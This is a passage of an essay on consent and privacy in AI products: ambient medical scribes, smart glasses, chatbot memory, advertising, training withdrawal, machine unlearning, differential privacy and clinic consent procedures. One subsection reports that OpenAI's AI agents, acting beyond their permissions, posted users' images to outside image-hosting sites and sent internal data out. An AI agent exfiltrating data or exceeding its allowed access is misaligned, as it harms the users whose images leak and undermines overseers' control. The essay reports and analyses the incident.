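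Children also live with the result for longer. Max could turn 18 and object to a recording his mother had accepted eleven years earlier, but he could not remove its influence from models already trained on it. The safest rule for a children's hospital would be to ask parents before using the scribe and to leave children's conversations out of training. The hospital should also ask children who are old enough to understand the question. A 15-year-old in therapy may speak less freely if she thinks her parents could read the transcript, even if they have consented to the recording.

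### Glasses, pendants and speakers

In a clinic or a meeting, someone could at least ask everyone present. People can also wear recorders in places where this is hardly possible. Clifford Chance warns employers about smart glasses and about recorders shaped like tie clips and credit cards. A person who walks past someone wearing smart glasses has no account, has seen no terms and will be gone in a few seconds.

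Dozens of consumers are suing Meta over claims that it secretly stores private videos from its AI glasses and trains models on them. According to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*, they have added claims on behalf of bystanders who never agreed to the recording or the training. The suit is an unusually direct test of whether the wearer's agreement with Meta can cover anyone else. On the ordinary view of consent it can't, though a court might still find that recording people in a public street violates none of their rights.

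In a second suit, *Subia v. Meta*, a wearer alleges that his glasses recorded several conversations although he had not said "Hey Meta", the phrase that is supposed to start a recording. *Meta AI Glasses Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026) reports that Meta says it has resolved the issue and that no court had certified a class by 27 November 2026. If the allegation is true, the recordings fail even a one-party consent rule unless someone else in the conversation had agreed, because the wearer did not know that the glasses were recording.

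Amazon has faced similar complaints about Alexa, the voice assistant in its home speakers. In April 2026 a federal judge in Washington state narrowed a lawsuit over secret recordings because Amazon had clearly disclosed that the speakers might switch on by accident. Grande (2026) reports in *Amazon Shakes Bulk Of Alexa Users' Secret Recordings Suit* that only some people who had not registered a device had adequately made individual wiretapping claims. The distinction is sensible, because a flatmate or a visiting grandmother may never have seen the terms given to the buyer.

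Makers of wearable devices could warn bystanders with a small light or a spoken announcement. A light helps only if people see it, know it means the device is recording, and can do something about the recording. At lunch, Lena might notice the light on Ana's pendant and ask her to switch the pendant off. Someone behind Ana in a queue can't see the light, and a stranger who does see it may take it for a battery indicator. Neither can learn from the light whether a company will train on the recording.

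An announcement is clearer than a recording light, but it has to reach people before they speak. Video call software can show a message to everyone who joins, including latecomers. On a train, an announcement every time a passenger sat down would be intolerable. So announcements can support consent in a closed meeting, but in public a warning mostly gives people a chance to move away, and someone who walks past a light has not agreed to be recorded.

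Manufacturers could measure how well their warnings work. A tester could sit in a café wearing smart glasses with the recording light on but the camera and microphone off. Researchers would ask people at nearby tables whether they had noticed the light, what they thought it meant and whether they would have objected to being recorded. If most had not noticed it, the manufacturer could not claim that the light notified people, let alone that they consented.

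### What changes when a machine does the repeating

People have always repeated what others told them. Ana could describe the lunch to a friend or write about it in her diary, and nobody would say she needed permission from Lena or her father. It may seem arbitrary to require their consent because she recorded it with a pendant.

The California Supreme Court gave a good answer in *Ribas* for people who take part in a conversation. The woman in that case could have told her friend about the call afterwards, but the court saw a substantial difference between repeating a conversation second-hand and letting an unannounced listener hear it as it happens, "whether that auditor be a person or mechanical device". A speaker can dispute someone else's version of a remark, but a recording preserves his exact words, which he had no chance to choose for that audience. Lena can therefore object to the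 pendant for reasons that would not apply to gossip.

This answer does not help the father. He said nothing at lunch, so everything the pendant recorded about him was already second-hand. Any complaint he has must be about what happens to the information later.

A recording lasts after the conversation ends. Lindsay Waninger, a scientist in New Jersey, lost her job in a remote meeting in February 2025. An AI notetaker called Fireflies.ai kept transcribing after she left the call, then sent her the transcript. According to Clifford Chance, one of the remaining participants said in it that they hoped her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man". She might never have learned of the remark without the notetaker. She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026, and the claim is unproven.

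Her colleagues would presumably have preferred the remark to disappear, as such remarks usually do. But keeping it helped the person they had excluded, so permanence can't simply be counted as a harm. Its effect depends on who gets the record. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out that doctors used to leave casual asides out of their notes, whereas a full transcript keeps them. Someone could request that transcript in a complaint or malpractice case, and a patient's passing comment about her brother's drug use could then reach lawyers.

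Search makes a lasting record much more useful. If each of Ana's 920 meetings a year takes half an hour, and people speak at 150 words a minute, the transcripts contain about 4.1 million words. Reading them would take about 276 hours, so nobody would do it out of curiosity, but searching them for "epilepsy" takes a second. Secrets kept in people's heads or filing cabinets were much harder to search all at once. A memory feature can even bring up the father's drinking in a later conversation without anyone searching for it.

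Training on the conversation adds less to the father's risk than storing it permanently and making it searchable. Ana mentioned his drinking once, so a model is unlikely to repeat it word for word. But training changes who benefits from the story and whether anyone can undo its use. A friend who hears about the father might use the story to give Ana better advice, while a company that trains on it uses it to improve a product for others. According to Barnes & Thornburg, Granola acknowledges in its privacy policy that it cannot extract data from a model after training. If the father objected by then, Ana and the company could delete little on his behalf.

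It would still be a mistake to require Ana to get her father's consent before she mentions him. That would let him stop her from getting help with a problem that is also hers. The same rule would stop a woman from asking a chatbot how to leave a violent husband. People are entitled to tell their own stories, which include other people. Ana may wrong her father if she passes on something he told her in confidence, but she would wrong him in the same way by telling a friend.

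The company can answer Ana's question about her father without his permission, just as a friend could. But answering her doesn't justify keeping a note about him for months or using the story in training, and Ana can't consent to either on his behalf. The study of scribes in primary care recommends that developers consider how notes and transcripts treat relatives and friends who have not consented, and ideally flag references to them. Flagging would miss some of these references. A filter that removes names will leave "my dad is drinking again" untouched, and anyone who knows whose account it came from will know who he is.

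## Consent over time: memory, new uses and withdrawal

Ana can consent to what a company does with her own words, but she consents on one day, and the company may use them for years. In that time the record grows, the company thinks of new uses for it, and Ana may change her mind. Consent to surgery rarely has these problems, because the surgeon performs one operation and then stops.

### From a remark to a memory

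Companies don't publish every detail of their memory features, but most work in roughly the same way. While Ana chats, or some time afterwards, a language model reads the conversation with an instruction to pick out details worth keeping. It turns them into short notes, such as "has epilepsy, avoids night shifts". The software stores each note under her account, often with an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the note's meaning).

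When Ana later asks about flights to Lisbon, the software computes an embedding for her question and looks for notes with similar embeddings. A common measure of similarity is q·m / (|q||m|), where q is the question's list of numbers and m is the note's. The result is close to 1 if the question and note concern much the same thing and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Because the software compares meanings rather than words, it can find the note about night shifts even though the question mentions neither work nor illness. It then adds the best matches to the model's input before the model answers. Some products skip the search and add a summary of all the notes to every conversation.

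The model's weights stay the same throughout, so a company can in principle remove a memory completely. But each step can go wrong. The model that writes the notes may mistake a joke, or a character in Ana's short story, for a fact about her. The search may bring up a true note at a bad moment. Suppose Ana plans a trip while sharing her screen with a client, and the chatbot's reply mentions that it left out overnight flights because of her epilepsy. Ana had switched memory on and typed the fact herself, but she hadn't pictured anyone else reading the reply.

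### What one early yes covers

Suppose Ana switched memory on in January, when she used the chatbot only for recipes. By October its notes cover her epilepsy, her father's drinking and her doubts about her job. The consent she gave in January applies to all of these notes, although neither she nor the company could have described them then. Even if the company accurately told her that it would remember useful details from her chats, she would have learned very little from that about what the record would contain.

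A defender of memory features can reply that Ana chose to say each of these things while memory was on. This is a good reply for facts she states knowingly. It is weaker if she has forgotten about the setting, and it doesn't cover what the software infers from her remarks.

Users seem to ask for very few of the memories that ChatGPT stores. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 users and found that the system had created 96% of them without a request. It found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28% of the entries and psychological insights about the user in 52%. Most entries (84%) were based directly on what the user had said. The sample is small, and the study came out before OpenAI's June 2026 version of the feature, so the current shares may differ.

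Language models can also infer facts that people never state. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving models the comments of real Reddit users and asking for attributes such as location, income and sex. The models, now several generations old, were right on the first guess up to 85% of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and the model names the city.

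A memory feature makes it easier to infer things a person never said, because it puts remarks from different months side by side. Ana might ask about ginger for nausea in March, giving up coffee in April and looser dresses in May. None of these questions would trouble her on its own, but together they suggest a pregnancy that she may not have told anyone about. Fifty notes make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, any of which might reveal something that neither note reveals alone. When Ana decides what to say today, she can't check what it might reveal when combined with everything she has said since January.

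Her early yes is therefore much better evidence that the company may store what she states than that it may store what the software infers. It would be better for the company not to store sensitive inferences unless she raises the subject. It could ask about each one, but the question "Shall I remember that you may be pregnant?" would alarm her while she was shopping for a dress.

Surveys suggest that many people want help with private matters but don't want companies to keep a record. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, cites two American surveys from 2024. In a Deloitte survey of nearly 4,000 consumers, 62% of those who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. In a Consumer Reports survey of over 2,000 adults, 45% said that chatbot companies should never store health information. Both surveys are now old,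 and people who have since found memory useful may answer differently. The 18 users whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed saw the benefits of memory but wanted to control what the system recorded, how it used that information and what it inferred.

### Taking a memory back

The usual controls let a user view, edit or delete memories, or avoid creating them by opening a temporary chat.

| Control | What it does | Where it falls short |
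|---|---|---|
| View | Shows a list or summary of memories | ChatGPT's summary may leave details out |
| Edit | Replaces a wrong or outdated memory | The old chat remains, and the software may draw the same conclusion from it again |
| Delete | Removes a saved memory | The same fact may survive in chats, files and connected apps |
| Temporary chat | Keeps a conversation out of history, memory and training | The user must choose it before she starts, and the company still keeps a copy for a while |

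To view, edit or delete memories, Ana has to go back and check, perhaps months after she said something. Temporary chat is the only one of these controls she can use in advance. OpenAI says its version neither uses nor creates memories, and Christakis found similar modes in Gemini, Claude and Grok. OpenAI and xAI, the company behind Grok, generally delete these chats within about 30 days.

But to use a temporary chat, Ana has to know in advance that the conversation will become sensitive. Someone who opens an ordinary chat to ask about headaches may be describing her marriage 20 minutes later. Companies could let users make a conversation temporary halfway through, which would also delete any notes the system has already taken from it. Temporary chats are also a poor choice for people managing a long illness, because they would have to explain it again each time.

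### A recording the patient could not have

ChatGPT users can see part of what the company has stored about them, but a patient may have no right to the recording of her own medical visit. According to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*, an ambient scribe was running in March 2026 during Gail Renee Raphael's last appointment with her primary care doctor, held by video at The Vancouver Clinic in Washington state. They discussed the doctor's failed attempts to find her a rheumatologist, and at the end the doctor said she was withdrawing as Raphael's physician. Raphael asked the clinic for the audio and then went to court to get it.

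Washington law gives patients a right to examine and copy their recorded healthcare information within 15 working days of a written request. The law exempts information compiled and used solely for purposes such as litigation, peer review or administration. On 7 August 2026, a Clark County Superior Court judge ruled in *Raphael v. Mantei* that helping a doctor write up a visit is an "administrative purpose", so the clinic could withhold the recording. Henry reports the ruling in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, written for the American Medical Association, which had filed a brief supporting the clinic.

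The Association argued that the audio is a temporary aid, like dictation or handwritten notes, and that only the final note contains the doctor's professional judgement. That is a fair point about the purpose of a medical record, but dictation contains only the doctor's words. The recording also contains the patient's words and anything the doctor left out of the note. Raphael wanted to know exactly what they had said to each other, and the note was a poor record of that.

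This is a trial court's decision, so it doesn't bind other courts, and the word "solely" allows a different result when a recording has other uses. If a vendor kept the audio for a year to improve its product, as the vendor in the NYU study planned to, a clinic would find it hard to argue that the recording served only its own administration. In the meantime, clinics should tell patients, before they agree to be recorded, that they may be unable to obtain a copy. Washington requires everyone's consent to a recording, and most people would probably assume they could later hear a recording they had to approve.

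### New uses for old conversations

A company can also change what it does with a record after people have agreed to its creation. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, compared the policies, help pages and screens of five chatbots between 1 and 23 February 2026 to find out what current terms allow. He covered text chats by adults on personal plans and did not audit what the companies do in practice.

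All five companies reserve the right to have people read chats, for reasons such as safety, support and improving their models. They say little about when a particular chat will reach a reviewer, and users normally can't find out whether a reviewer has read theirs. Google is the most candid, telling Gemini users not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Christakis treats this as a benchmark for interface warnings, although his table places it in the Gemini Apps Privacy Hub, which users may never open. He also points out that under European guidance, a company can't use such a warning to shift its legal duties onto users.

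Two other terms can undo choices that users think they have made. The table gives the position in February 2026.

| Chatbot | If the user rates a reply | What may outlast a deleted chat |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | No separate limit stated for reviewed chats |
| Gemini | Google may use the feedback to improve its models | Reviewed chats, for up to three years |
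| Claude | Anthropic may keep the feedback for up to five years | Flagged chats, for up to two years, and their safety scores, for up to seven |
| Grok | xAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | No separate limit stated for reviewed chats |
| DeepSeek | Not described | No separate limit stated for reviewed chats |

Suppose Ana has switched training off, and a reply gives the wrong dose for her epilepsy medicine. She clicks the thumbs-down button, and OpenAI may now train on the entire conversation. Developers have good reason to want such conversations, because wrong answers are what they most need to fix. But Ana meant only to report a bad answer. She doesn't know that clicking the button counts as permission, so on Millum and Bromwich's account she hasn't given any. OpenAI could let her choose by asking after the click, "May we use this conversation to fix the problem?"

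If Anthropic's systems flag a chat in 2026, the company may keep the text until 2028 and the scores until 2033, even if the user deletes the chat and naturally assumes that nothing remains. The scores are numbers that help the company check its safety filters. Keeping them is less intrusive than keeping the chat, but for five years after the text is gone, the company may still have a record that the conversation was flagged.

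Advertising is a clearer case of a new use. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for logged-in American adults on its Free and Go plans. Personalised advertising is on by default, and if memory is also on, ChatGPT uses past chats and stored memories to choose the ads. By contrast, according to Christakis in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, the head of Google DeepMind said there were no plans for ads in Gemini, and Anthropic advertised Claude's lack of them during the Super Bowl.

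Someone who switched memory on in 2024 let OpenAI keep notes so that the chatbot could help her. Using those notes to choose which ads to show her is a different act, as it would be if a doctor used a patient's chart to decide which company's brochures to hand her. OpenAI can say that it doesn't sell users' data and that ads help pay for a free service. Both points reduce the harm to users, but neither shows that users gave permission. In the Consumer Reports survey, only 5% accepted the sale or sharing of their chatbot data for purposes such as targeted advertising. That isn't quite OpenAI's practice, since it chooses the ads without passing the data on, but the result gives little reason to presume that users would agree.

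A sensible rule is that a new use should apply only to what people say after they hear about it, unless they agree to include older material. Dynamic consent would give them a place to give that agreement. The rule is workable, because Anthropic did something close to it in 2025, when it applied its new training terms only to new chats and old chats that users resumed.

Christakis would go further for the most sensitive conversations. He proposes a "Sealed Mode", a clearly labelled area for subjects such as health. The company would not train on these chats or use them for advertising, would delete them quickly and would let staff read them only in exceptional cases. Memories formed there would stay there, so a person with epilepsy could have both continuity and privacy. Apple already processes some AI requests on servers it designed to be unable to keep the data, which suggests that parts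 of the plan are feasible. Safety may be the hardest part, since a company that can't read a conversation is less able to notice abuse or a user in danger. Christakis therefore allows narrow exceptions that the company would have to define in advance. Sealed Mode would help with consent because the company would already have ruled out most later uses, so Ana would not have to foresee them all.

### Images that agents posted online

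Some of what happens to people's data is unplanned. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had sent data from the company's training and testing systems to outside websites. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, company discloses new security incidents* that the company had found 53 instances of agents posting images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. The links were unlisted, which makes a page harder to find but doesn't restrict access to it. OpenAI had most of the images taken down and was still trying to remove the rest.

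The Reuters report *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, published in The Jerusalem Post, explains that the agents had access to the images because OpenAI uses anonymised user data for part of its training. The company declined to say when the agents had posted the images or whether the images showed real people. It is also unclear whether 53 is the number of images or of users, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026).

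News reports describe these users' permission for training differently. The Brussels Times writes that they "had agreed" to it, while Mills writes that OpenAI could use their data "because they had not opted out". Both phrases probably describe the same setting. Training is on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts, so the fact that it was on for these users doesn't show that they had ever seen the setting. There is no public figure for how many of them made a deliberate choice.

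OpenAI may not know whose images were leaked. Before training, it removes account details and filters out names, contact details and account numbers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, reports that the company says it can't link the images back to accounts. *Des images d’utilisateurs d’OpenAI publiées sans autorisation* (Begeek, 2026) points out that it therefore can't warn the people affected. Anonymisation protected these users while the images stayed inside the company, but it also kept them from finding out when the images became public. Removing names doesn't fully protect them either, because a photograph of a face can identify someone.

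Even a user who had deliberately allowed training had not allowed anyone to publish her pictures. OpenAI accepts this, and called the posting "not an appropriate use of this data". On Millum and Bromwich's view, her consent to the training may still be valid, because people can accept risks that nobody yet knows about. That defence depends on what OpenAI knew when it asked for her consent. Three people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that anonymised data might still contain personal details and might leak while a model worked. Reuters doesn't say when the three first recognised this.

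The risk has been known since at least September. In a well-run drug trial, researchers who discover a new side effect tell the people already enrolled, who can then decide whether to stay. OpenAI could similarly message every user whose training setting is on, without identifying the owners of the images. Many would probably leave the setting alone, since the known cases are very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. But OpenAI expects its review of the agents' activity to take months, and 53 is only the number it had found by then.

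### Leaving a trial and leaving a model

A user who wants to leave might expect the same rights as a research participant. Participants can leave a trial at any time without giving a reason, but they can't always have their data removed. In American drug trials, guidance from the Food and Drug Administration requires researchers to keep the data they collected before a participant withdrew. If people who fell ill could remove their results, a dangerous drug might look safe.

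Biobanks usually give participants more control. UK Biobank, which holds samples and health records from about 500,000 volunteers, set out three degrees of withdrawal in its *Ethics and Governance Framework*. With "no further contact", it stops contacting the participant but continues to use her samples and follow her medical records. With "no further access", it also stops collecting new information about her. With "no further use", it destroys her samples and stops supplying her data to researchers, though it can't remove her data from completed studies.

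When someone withdraws consent, an AI company that leaves their chats out of future training but doesn't change its finished models is doing roughly what a good biobank does. This is a reasonable default, because withdrawing consent ends a permission without making earlier uses wrong. If someone lends a friend her car and later asks for it back, the friend did nothing wrong by driving it before she asked.

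The comparison is too favorable to the company in one respect, though. A completed medical study usually results in a published paper that reports averages, whereas a trained model continues to answer questions and make money for the company, with a small chance of reproducing text from its training data. Developers may also build the next model on top of the old one or train it on the old one's answers, which can pass on some of what the old model learned. A company that promises "no further use" should state whether the promise covers these later models.

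People who never gave valid consent have a stronger claim than people who gave it and later changed their minds. The US Federal Trade Commission accused Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, of misleading users about its face recognition technology. In 2021 the Commission required the company to delete the face recognition models it had built with users' photos, along with the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts. The case shows that a regulator can make a company delete a model, though it is unlikely to order the deletion of a general chatbot because one user misread a consent screen.

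### Why deleting the file leaves the model unchanged

A model with a single weight, θ, is enough to show the problem. Suppose θ starts at 0, and each training example x moves it halfway towards x, to θ + ½(x − θ). Ana's example is 8 and Ben's is 2.

1. Training on Ana's example moves the weight from 0 to 4.
2. Training on Ben's example moves it from 4 to 3, halfway towards 2.
3. Ana withdraws, and the company deletes the file that contains her 8. The weight is still 3, because deleting a file doesn't recalculate anything.
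4. The company tries to reverse Ana's step by subtracting the 4 it added. The weight becomes −1.
5. The company starts again from 0 with only Ben's example. The weight becomes 1, which is what it would have been if Ana had never taken part.

Subtraction fails because Ben's step depended on Ana's. His example lowered the weight by 1 after hers, but it would have raised the weight by 1 without hers. A chatbot has billions of weights, and its training continues for many steps after any one sentence. Each of those steps starts from weights that the sentence helped to set.

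A single remark such as Ana's is unlikely to resurface, but models can memorise long passages of some texts. Christakis describes a Stanford and Yale study in which Gemini 2.5 reproduced 76.8% of a Harry Potter novel and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. The researchers could prompt the models with the opening words of a famous book, but a stranger would rarely know how one of Ana's chats began. Google tested its Gemini 2 models and found no personal information in the outputs it classed as memorised.

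### What retraining, unlearning and differential privacy can promise

Retraining from scratch without Ana's data gives the strongest result. The new model is one the company could have built if she had never used the product, as long as the company also removed copies of her chats and anything derived from them, such as a reviewer's improved answer. But no company will pay to repeat months of computing for one person, so in practice she has to wait until the company next trains a model from scratch. Retraining also doesn't affect old models that other people have already downloaded.

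*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed a way to get the same guarantee as full retraining with less computation. The developer splits the data into separate groups, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. When someone withdraws, only the model trained on that person's group needs retraining. With 20 groups, one withdrawal takes about a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining. But if 100 people withdraw at once and their data is spread at random, they will affect on average 20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), or about 19.9, of the 20 groups, so almost no computation is saved. Each small model also learns from less data, which is a serious handicap for a chatbot.

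Most recent machine unlearning methods therefore remove data only approximately. The developer keeps the finished model and adjusts its weights, for instance by training it to make the unwanted text less probable. Training continues on other text to preserve the model's general abilities. This takes much less computation than retraining, but developers can usually claim only that the model will behave, on certain tests, as if it had forgotten the unwanted text.

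That promise can fail under a different test. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning methods designed to keep a model useful. The models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average after unlearning, but 83% once their weights were stored with fewer digits, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. The unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding them undid most of it. Better methods may pass this test, but the result shows that a model can appear to have lost information that it still largely retains.

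Unlearning also has a limit that better methods can't remove. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that removing a piece of training data doesn't stop a model from producing the same information. If Lena has also written about her sister's epilepsy, a model could still learn about it from what Lena wrote. The company could filter the model's answers, but that would hide the information without removing it.

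Differential privacy works in advance, by limiting how much any one contribution can affect the model. During training, the software caps the size of each example's influence and adds random noise. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one contribution. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

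A small ε means strong protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1, including Ana's contribution can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from δ. If ε is 2, the factor is about 7.4. Filters and approximate unlearning can't offer this guarantee, which holds against any extraction method people invent later.

The first drawback of differential privacy is that it makes models perform worse. Google used it throughout the training of *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with a billion weights, with an ε of at most 2. Google estimated that the model performed about as well as ordinary models from some five years earlier. Later private models may have narrowed the gap.

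The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as "one contribution". VaultGemma's guarantee covers a stretch of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), not everything a person has written. If Ana's epilepsy appears in ten such stretches, the combined ε could be as high as 20. The factor would then be about 485 million, which makes the guarantee almost meaningless. A chatbot company would need to protect each user's whole history, which takes more noise or more users. Differential privacy also only limits how much difference Ana's data makes to a model. It doesn't let her withdraw from the model, and she may still object to helping the company at all.

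### An honest withdrawal clause

A company that trains on chats could accurately say this:

> You can stop us training on your chats at any time. We will then leave them out of every training run that starts afterwards, but runs already under way may still use them. We cannot remove what our existing models have learned from your chats, and we may keep using those models and build new ones from them. We will delete our stored copies within 30 days, except chats that our staff have reviewed, which we keep for up to three years. Rating an answer will not change your choice. If your data leaks after we have removed your name from it, we may be unable to tell you.

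The periods would differ between companies, and a company with better practices could promise more. It might retrain from scratch every year without the chats of people who have left, and give the date by which it will retire the last model trained on those chats. If it offers unlearning, it should say how it tested the result and whether it repeated the test on the compressed version that users receive. For memory, the clause can be much simpler because the company can keep a stronger promise: "When you delete a fact, we will delete the note, the passages it came from and anything we inferred from it." OpenAI can't yet promise this for ChatGPT, where users have to find and delete each copy themselves.

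The company should show the clause before people agree, not only when they try to leave, because many people in Malki and colleagues' survey wrongly thought that opting out works retroactively. Some people who read the clause would refuse because they understood that part of their decision was permanent, and the company would collect less data as a result.

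## A consent procedure that can be tested

An accurate clause helps only the people who understand it, and a clinic or company can't tell who does without checking. Medical researchers have run dozens of randomised trials to find better ways to explain consent. People seem to learn most when someone talks with them and checks what they understood.

### What helps people understand

Flory and Emanuel reviewed 42 trials in 2004 and concluded that the most effective method was more one-on-one conversation between participants and a member of the study team or a neutral educator. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve consent, some of them from the same trials. The table shows how many attempts produced a statistically significant improvement. The 2004 counts are taken from the summary in *The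 CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies*. The last column is the median gain in test scores, calculated from the scores in the 2013 review.

| Method | Flory and Emanuel | Nishimura and colleagues | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, audio or computer presentation | 3 of 12 | 5 of 16 | 4 points |
| Shorter or clearer form | 6 of 15 | 9 of 22 | 3 points |
| Longer conversation | 3 of 5 | 3 of 6 | 10.5 points |
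| Testing with correction | 5 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 11 points |

The larger gains in the last two rows are rough estimates because they come from only nine comparisons. Nishimura and colleagues rank better forms among the most effective methods because their pooled estimate of the gain was 1.73 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average), compared with 0.53 for longer conversations. The figure for forms is hard to believe. If the standard deviation is 15 points, it implies a gain of about 26 points, which is larger than the gain in any of the 21 form comparisons with published scores. In more than half of those, the gain was three points or less. In one of the successful comparisons, the researchers had only changed an opt-in to an opt-out, without making the form clearer.

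Improving a consent form doesn't help people who don't read it. *Interactive Informed Consent* describes a study in an emergency department where 1,312 people agreed to take part in a survey. Only 53% read the two-page form at all, and most of those who did spent less than a minute on it.

Conversation helps more, but not always. When a nurse telephoned cancer patients after the usual explanation, they scored an average of 83%, compared with 66% for patients who got no call. In another trial, an extra talk with the doctor enrolling patients raised scores only from 60% to 63%.

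Testing with correction means asking people questions, explaining what they got wrong and asking again. In a trial with 100 older volunteers, those who could repeat a quiz up to three times scored 89%, compared with 69% for the others. The two comparisons that were not statistically significant involved only 24 and 32 people and still showed gains of about ten points. But Flory and Emanuel warned that higher scores in such trials may reflect memorised answers rather than understanding.

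In teach-back, people explain in their own words what they have been told, which makes memorising less useful. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a systematic review in which interactive methods appeared to work best, particularly those with feedback or teach-back. Yet in a 2021 survey of American hospital residents, only 17% said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans back to them.

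The evidence on video is mixed. *Enhancing Informed Consent* (Jamal, Samnani and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies and found that video or computer-based consent roughly doubled the odds of knowing the right answer (odds ratio 2.21). If half of patients would otherwise know a fact, that would raise the share to about 69%. But the results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any one clinic. *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* (Cohen, Byrom and colleagues, 2023) found that electronic consent improved understanding of at least some points in six of the ten studies with the best tests. Electronic consent also took people longer. Some of this review's authors worked for AstraZeneca or for a company that sells electronic consent systems.

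*Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (Gouda, Glover and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial, which found no benefit from adding a video. Researchers randomly assigned 1,535 people considering a heart study to read an 11-page text alone or with a 13.5-minute video featuring a doctor, a patient or an animation. Whichever version they had seen, between 84% and 87% of those who agreed to join passed a short test. Such high scores left little room for improvement, but the result also suggests that a video repeating the text adds little. A company that wants people to understand its settings page should probably spend money on testing their understanding before it spends any on a video.

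### The third who still did not pass

Correction doesn't bring everyone up to the standard. In *Exploring understanding of “understanding”*, Beskow and Weinfurt describe the biobank study in which a third of people still missed an essential fact after a second try. The panel of experts chose those facts over three rounds, and each fact needed the support of at least 70% of the panel. The researchers gave the quiz to a national sample of Americans, who had to get every question right to pass.

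A test that requires full marks is hard to pass. If a quiz had ten questions, and people had a 96% chance of getting each one right, only about 66% would pass. So the result shows only that a third of the public missed something the panel had called essential, not that they understood little about the biobank.

Beskow and Weinfurt interviewed about half of the panel. One expert said of the panel's reluctance to exclude these people, "We all kinda backed down." More than three-quarters of the interviewees still wanted a minimum standard, but about half would have enrolled people who did not meet it. Some thought a willing adult should be free to decide with the information she had. Others cited the low risk, a biobank's other safeguards or the value of the research. An ethicist who disagreed said, "If we're going to get consent, it ought to mean something." Almost none of the interviewees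 changed their answers when asked about a trial of a new cancer drug, although they thought understanding mattered more there.

Their reluctance is easier to defend in medicine than it would be for AI training. Someone turned away from a cancer trial may lose a chance of treatment, and someone turned away from a biobank can't contribute to research she cares about. If a company leaves Ana's chats out of training because she misunderstood the question, she keeps the same chatbot and loses almost nothing. The company can therefore treat a failed check as a "no" without punishing her. Losing memory would affect her more, because she would have to explain her epilepsy again in every chat.

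### What the California guide and the UC Davis survey leave out

A clinic that wants to improve how it gets consent for its ambient scribe can start from the spoken script in CTRC's guide for California. In the script, the doctor tells the patient that the tool will record the conversation, that it is optional and that refusing will not affect her care, and then asks for permission. CTRC also tells clinics to stop recording at once if a patient withdraws consent, but the script has no line informing the patient that she can withdraw it.

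The doctor also doesn't say which company gets the audio, how long the company keeps it, or whether it trains AI on the audio. She calls the tool "secure" and says the recording "is not used for your care beyond documentation". That last statement covers only the patient's care, but a patient could easily take it as a promise that nobody will use the recording for anything else.

The guide's sample chart entry records consent to audio recording "for documentation purposes". A vendor that also trained on the audio would exceed that consent. CTRC's advice that clinics don't need written consent likewise applies to tools used "solely" to support documentation, so a clinic whose vendor trains on recordings shouldn't rely on that advice.

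The UC Davis Health survey can help clinics decide when and how to tell patients about the scribe. In early 2024, Leiserowitz and colleagues emailed the survey to 9,171 patients, and 1,893 completed it. When asked when they would like to hear about the scribe, 43% chose when they made the appointment, 15% when they arrived at the clinic and 32% when they arrived in the examination room. Spoken explanation was the most popular method (57%), followed by email (45%).

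These patients were not typical, since about 87% were over 50, compared with roughly 45% of the system's clinic patients, and the survey went out only in English. They also knew little about the tool. The invitation described a device like a mobile phone that listens and writes notes, which the doctor would review. It did not mention a vendor, storage or training, and it asked patients to focus on the note-taking. So although 48% expected the scribe to improve their visits and only 19% expected it to make them worse, the survey can't show how patients would respond to a full description.

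Leiserowitz and colleagues say the NYU study supports their conclusion that most patients would accept a scribe after suitable education. They cite the high rate of agreement after the brief script but not the much lower rate after the fuller one. They prepared clinicians to answer questions about security and how long the system keeps data, but that helps only patients who think to ask.

### A procedure for a clinic

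Suppose the vendor deletes recordings after 30 days unless the patient lets it keep them for a year for training. When a patient books an appointment, the clinic sends her a short explanation with two questions, one about note-taking and one about training. The message also covers details that would take too long to explain at the desk, such as whether a court could obtain the recording and whether she can have a copy.

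If she hasn't answered by the time she arrives, a receptionist asks her in a quiet place, so that she doesn't have to refuse her own doctor. One of the physicians in the study by Lawrence and colleagues asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" The receptionist says:

> The doctor can use software from [company] to record your visit and draft her notes. The company keeps the recording for 30 days. If you'd rather not, she'll write the notes herself, and nothing else will change. May she use it?

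If the patient says yes, the receptionist asks the second question:

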